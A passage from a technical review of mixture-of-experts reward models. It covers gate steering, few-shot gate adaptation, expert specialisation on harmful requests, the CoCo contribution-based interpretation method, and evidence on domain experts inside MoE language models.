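Expert 3 clearly passes, beating the next-best expert on cooking by almost seven points. Expert 4 is the best on science fiction, but it is also the best on academic and professional questions, which the gate mostly routes to other experts. Expert 2 has a specialisation score of 7.5 on professional questions even though Expert 4 is 1.3 points better there. The score is positive because Experts 0, 1 and 3 do badly on those questions.

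Wang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the gate, which often fails to choose the strongest expert, rather than to the experts themselves. The table only partly supports this. Sending each category to its best expert would give 68.9% accuracy, which is below both the 69.6% the mixture reached in that run and the 70.5% a single head reached. Better routing between categories would therefore not recover the loss, although better routing within a category might. Their breakdown of the loss by category is hard to use because the listed losses average about four points, while the overall loss in the same run is 0.9.

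### Moving the weights by hand

The evidence so far shows a correlation between experts and subjects. To test cause and effect, Wang and colleagues changed the gate's weights directly. They trained mixtures of ten experts on RPR with the relevant criterion added to each prompt, then removed the criterion at test time so that only the changed weights could steer the model. For each criterion, they picked the expert that had received the largest share of that criterion's examples, set its weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and scaled down the others.

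The next measure was how often adding the expert corrected a wrong choice. The sparse mixture had the highest rate, 4.2 points above the strongest rival on average, and its rate passed 60% when the chosen expert got all the weight. It rarely turned right choices into wrong ones.

This is good evidence that the experts in a sparse mixture do different things, with two qualifications. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so part of the effect comes from the experts simply being different, whatever their subjects. The training prompts also included the criteria, so the gate could use them as labels even though the experts had none.

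### Adapting with fifty examples

If the experts hold distinct preferences, it should be possible to fit the model to a new user by changing only the gate. Wang and colleagues tested this with mixtures of 20 experts that had learned from preference-700K, a collection of pairs from many sources, and had never been trained on RPR. They froze the experts and updated the gate on 50 examples of each of seven RPR criteria, using the Hedge method from MiCRo. For each example, Hedge computes target weights

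wₖ ∝ pₖ · e^(−Lₖ/τ), where Lₖ = −log σ(mₖ)

and trains the gate to reproduce them. The constant τ sets how sharply the targets favour the better experts, and Wang and colleagues used 0.001. At that value, an expert with a loss of 0.60 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one with a loss of 0.61, if they started equal. In effect, each example votes for a single expert.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
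|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| SARM | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| Sparse mixture | 46.3% | 72.1% |

The sparse mixture gained 14 points after five examples and 25.8 in total. SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from named features, came second. ArmoRM changed little, although its 19 heads are the only labeled ones in the comparison.

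The starting accuracies are below 50%, which makes the gain less remarkable than it looks. A single reward model without experts scored 45.2% on this test, choosing the more creative answer 18.5% of the time and the funnier one 30.2%. Reversing its choices on the five criteria (of seven) where it did worse than chance would raise its average to 72.6%, slightly above the sparse mixture. Fifty examples are usually enough to decide whether to reverse the choices on a criterion. So the test mostly shows that a sparse mixture contains experts with opposite preferences that the gate can switch between, while the experts in an ordinary mixture all favor the same kinds of answers.

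The sparse mixture had a smaller advantage in other tests. On simulated individual users, where every mixture started above 90%, it gained 2.5 points to reach 94.1%, while the ordinary mixture lost 0.7. After training on a different dataset, LMArena, the sparse mixture reached 79.2% on the seven criteria, compared with 78.7% for the ordinary mixture and 80.0% for a plain ensemble with adjustable weights. The penalties' effect on adaptation evidently depends on the training data.

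### The expert for harmful requests

On preference-700K the natural groups are unknown, so Wang and colleagues had a language model describe them. For each of the 20 experts, the model received the 20 prompts on which the gate weighted that expert most and wrote a short description of what they had in common. To check each description, the researchers had another language model judge whether each of 200 other prompts fitted it. They then correlated those judgements with the gate's weights and called the result description fidelity. The specialisation score is defined slightly differently here, as an expert's accuracy on the tenth of test prompts where it has the most weight, minus the average accuracy of all 20 experts on those prompts.

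The sparse mixture averaged 0.38 for fidelity and 15.13 for specialisation, compared with 0.29 and 0.09 for the ordinary mixture. The ordinary mixture's gate again showed some recognisable pattern, but its experts hardly differed. Overall accuracy was 83.8% for the sparse mixture, 84.8% for the ordinary one and 83.5% for a single head.

Some experts turned into strong specialists, but those for harmful requests did not.

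| What the prompts have in common | Description fidelity | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive mathematics problems | 0.42 | 32.00 |
| Procedures with numbers or lists | 0.51 | 25.98 |
| Legal or procedural advice | 0.33 | 24.32 |
| Harmful, illegal or policy-violating requests (Expert 5) | 0.43 | 7.97 |
| Illegal, harmful or unethical activities (Expert 18) | 0.36 | 6.76 |
| Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities (Expert 13) | 0.62 | 3.35 |

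Three of the 20 experts formed around harmful requests. Expert 13 ties for the highest fidelity, so its description predicts very well when the gate will use it. But its specialisation score is the lowest, at 3.35 points, which is about 17 of the 500 pairs in the tenth of the test set that it handles most.

Wang and colleagues do not explain this low score, and what follows is inference. Duplication among the experts explains very little of it. The gate uses Experts 5 and 18 on nearly the same prompts (their weights correlate at 0.96), and Expert 13 may resemble them. If those two judged Expert 13's prompts exactly as well as it does, they would raise the average its score is measured against. Even then, they are only two of 20 experts, and excluding them would raise the score from 3.35 to about 3.7.

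Harmful requests may instead be easy for all 20 experts. Many pairs probably contrast a refusal with an answer that complies, and the frozen network, which is already a reward model, may represent that difference clearly enough for every head to pick it up. If the average expert is right 90% of the time, no expert can score above 10. The mathematics expert could score 32 only because the average expert was right on at most 68% of its prompts.

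All the experts may also do poorly because the training labels conflict. The pairs come from many sources, and some annotators prefer a refusal where others prefer a helpful answer. Tanwar and Atanasova's specialists, each trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, scored opposite answers higher on such prompts. A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't separate pairs by the kind of annotator who labelled them.

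These two explanations make different predictions. If harmful requests are easy, all the experts should have high accuracy on Expert 13's prompts, and if the labels conflict, all should have low accuracy. Wang and colleagues published each expert's accuracy by category for the Reddit test but not for these prompts.

The gate learned to send harmful requests to one expert more easily than that expert learned to judge them better than the others. Requests about dangerous and sexual subjects use distinctive words, so a gate trained with penalties that favour clear groups will separate them early, whether or not they need to be judged by a different standard. The same could be true of HARM's gate and offensive posts.

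When Wang and colleagues raised the number of experts from 10 to 50, the specialisation score fell steadily, meaning that the experts became harder to tell apart. Description fidelity, which reflects how easily the groups can be named, rose until 30 experts and then levelled off.

Experts that form without labels raise a safety concern because nobody chose their preferences. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each of MiCRo's heads on safety datasets and masking any head that gives unusually high scores to answers people rejected. Masking works if only one head has the bad preference. In an ordinary mixture, the heads are nearly the same, so the others would still have it.

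### CoCo: what an expert adds to the decision

The descriptions above are based only on prompts, so they show what an expert receives but not which answers it favours. Suppose expert A has a gate weight of 0.9 on some pair and scores the two answers only 0.1 apart, while expert B has a weight of 0.1 and prefers the other answer by 3 points. A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the margin and B contributes 0.1 × −3 = −0.3, for a total of −0.21. B's preference therefore determines the result, although a reader looking only at the gate weights would credit A.

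In *Beyond Routing Weights* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues interpret experts using this product of gate weight and score difference, a method they call Contribution-Contrast (CoCo). For each expert, they take the ten validation pairs with the largest products, ignoring the sign, and give a language model the prompts, both answers, and a mark showing which answer the expert favoured. They also keep the three training penalties but apply them to each expert's share of the total contribution instead of to the gate's weights.

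CoCo's descriptions specify the kind of answer an expert rewards, sometimes along with a subject. On Reddit, the sparse mixture had an expert for prompts that ask "for legal advice or information about rights and laws". CoCo's closest equivalent is "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps". Another CoCo description describes only a style, "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". Five human annotators rated CoCo's groups of examples as the most coherent and its descriptions as the best.

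The researchers then tested how well the selected examples represent each expert. For each expert, they selected the highest-ranked pairs, ranking by gate weight for the sparse mixture and by contribution for CoCo, and measured four things. The last, advantage, is the expert's accuracy minus the other experts' average accuracy on the same pairs. Both models had 20 experts, and the figures are averages over five runs.

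| Data and model | Expert agrees with the whole model | Decisions that change if the expert is removed | Expert's accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700K, sparse mixture | 87.9% | 0.64% | 78.3% | 17.84 |
| 700K, CoCo | 97.4% | 1.29% | 94.4% | 1.68 |
| Reddit, sparse mixture | 61.6% | 2.18% | 52.2% | 0.07 |
| Reddit, CoCo | 92.9% | 7.23% | 85.1% | 3.24 |

CoCo's experts have high agreement and accuracy partly because of how CoCo picks its examples. It picks pairs on which an expert contributes a great deal, meaning the expert strongly prefers one answer, and strong preferences tend to be correct and decisive. The other experts usually get these pairs right too. On 700K, CoCo's experts were 94.4% accurate, and the others averaged 92.7% on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that agreement alone means little, because a mixture trained without any penalties had 99.8% agreement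 but an advantage of only 0.11.

Removing an expert is the more demanding test, and it rarely changes the model's choice. Even on the pairs where a CoCo expert contributes most, the model makes the same choice without it 98.7% of the time on 700K and 92.8% on Reddit. The descriptions may still be accurate, but few decisions depend on any single expert. The figures also vary unevenly with the number of experts. In single runs on Reddit, removing an expert changed 0.06% of decisions with 10 experts, 7.94% with 20 and 0.50% with 30.

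The sparse mixture's advantage was 17.84 on 700K but only 0.07 on Reddit, even though an earlier Reddit test had found clear specialisation. The two Reddit results differ mostly because the earlier test used only five experts. When Wang and colleagues varied the number on Reddit for CoCo's comparison, the sparse mixture's advantage was 5.06 with five experts, 2.84 with ten and about zero with 20 or more. Scarce data can't be the whole reason that 20 experts worked on 700K and not on Reddit, because both training sets had 36,000 pairs. More likely, 700K contains more kinds of task that need different judgements, such as mathematics, programming and summarising, while all the Reddit pairs are forum replies. This is also an inference, but it fits the finding that specialisation falls as the number of experts grows.

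How specialised an expert looks also depends on how researchers choose the examples. When Wang and colleagues ranked pairs for the same CoCo-trained Reddit model, its experts had an advantage of 1.21 with ranking by gate weight, 6.58 by score difference and 6.21 by contribution, the signal CoCo uses. On this measure, contribution did better than gate weight and slightly worse than score difference alone.

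None of CoCo's 20 expert descriptions on 700K mentions harmful requests. The closest describes an expert that favours "Detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections". Some expert may still receive harmful requests, since the descriptions emphasise how experts judge rather than which prompts they receive. Preferring explanations to refusals is appropriate when someone asks why a joke is racist, but it could reward harmful answers if the gate also sends that expert questions about how to hurt people. We can't tell from the description alone whether the gate does this.

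### Domain experts inside language models

The same question arises about large language models that have experts in their layers, as UMM-RM does during training. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for such specialists in ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. They first ranked the tokens of a question by how much each affects the model's loss, and called the top ones domain-specific. An expert then scores highly for a subject if the gate uses it often there and mostly for those tokens:

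g(e) = P(e | domain) · [P(specific token | e) − P(common token | e)]

Tripling the gate's weight for the single highest-scoring expert improved all ten models on mathematics questions, by 3% to 45%. Boosting about 1% of the experts produced average gains over four subjects ranging from 1.5 points for one Qwen3 model to 14.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

Do and colleagues conclude that domain experts exist. Steering is a better test of this than looking at weights, but some of their results are uneven. On biology questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% unsteered, 73.6% with five experts boosted, 78.7% with 20 and 74.1% with 50. A multiplier of 0.1, which should weaken the 20 experts, gave 77.0%, slightly above the unsteered score. If the model needed those experts for biology, weakening them should have lowered the score.

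Other work from 2026 finds much less order in the routing. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), an expert's inputs are more related than a random collection, but they still span many small, unconnected subjects, so one label rarely describes an expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) traces routing to the geometry of the model's hidden states and concludes that we should not expect it to match human categories without an explicit training objective. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares several training losses. Routing stayed diffuse under ordinary training and under a loss that balances the load between experts. A loss that ties tasks to experts sent most of each task to one expert, with about the same accuracy, and often slightly higher accuracy when there were many experts. In the Reddit reward models, the sparse mixture's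 penalties reduced performance by 2.7 points, but an important difference is that those penalties do not use task labels, as the task loss does.
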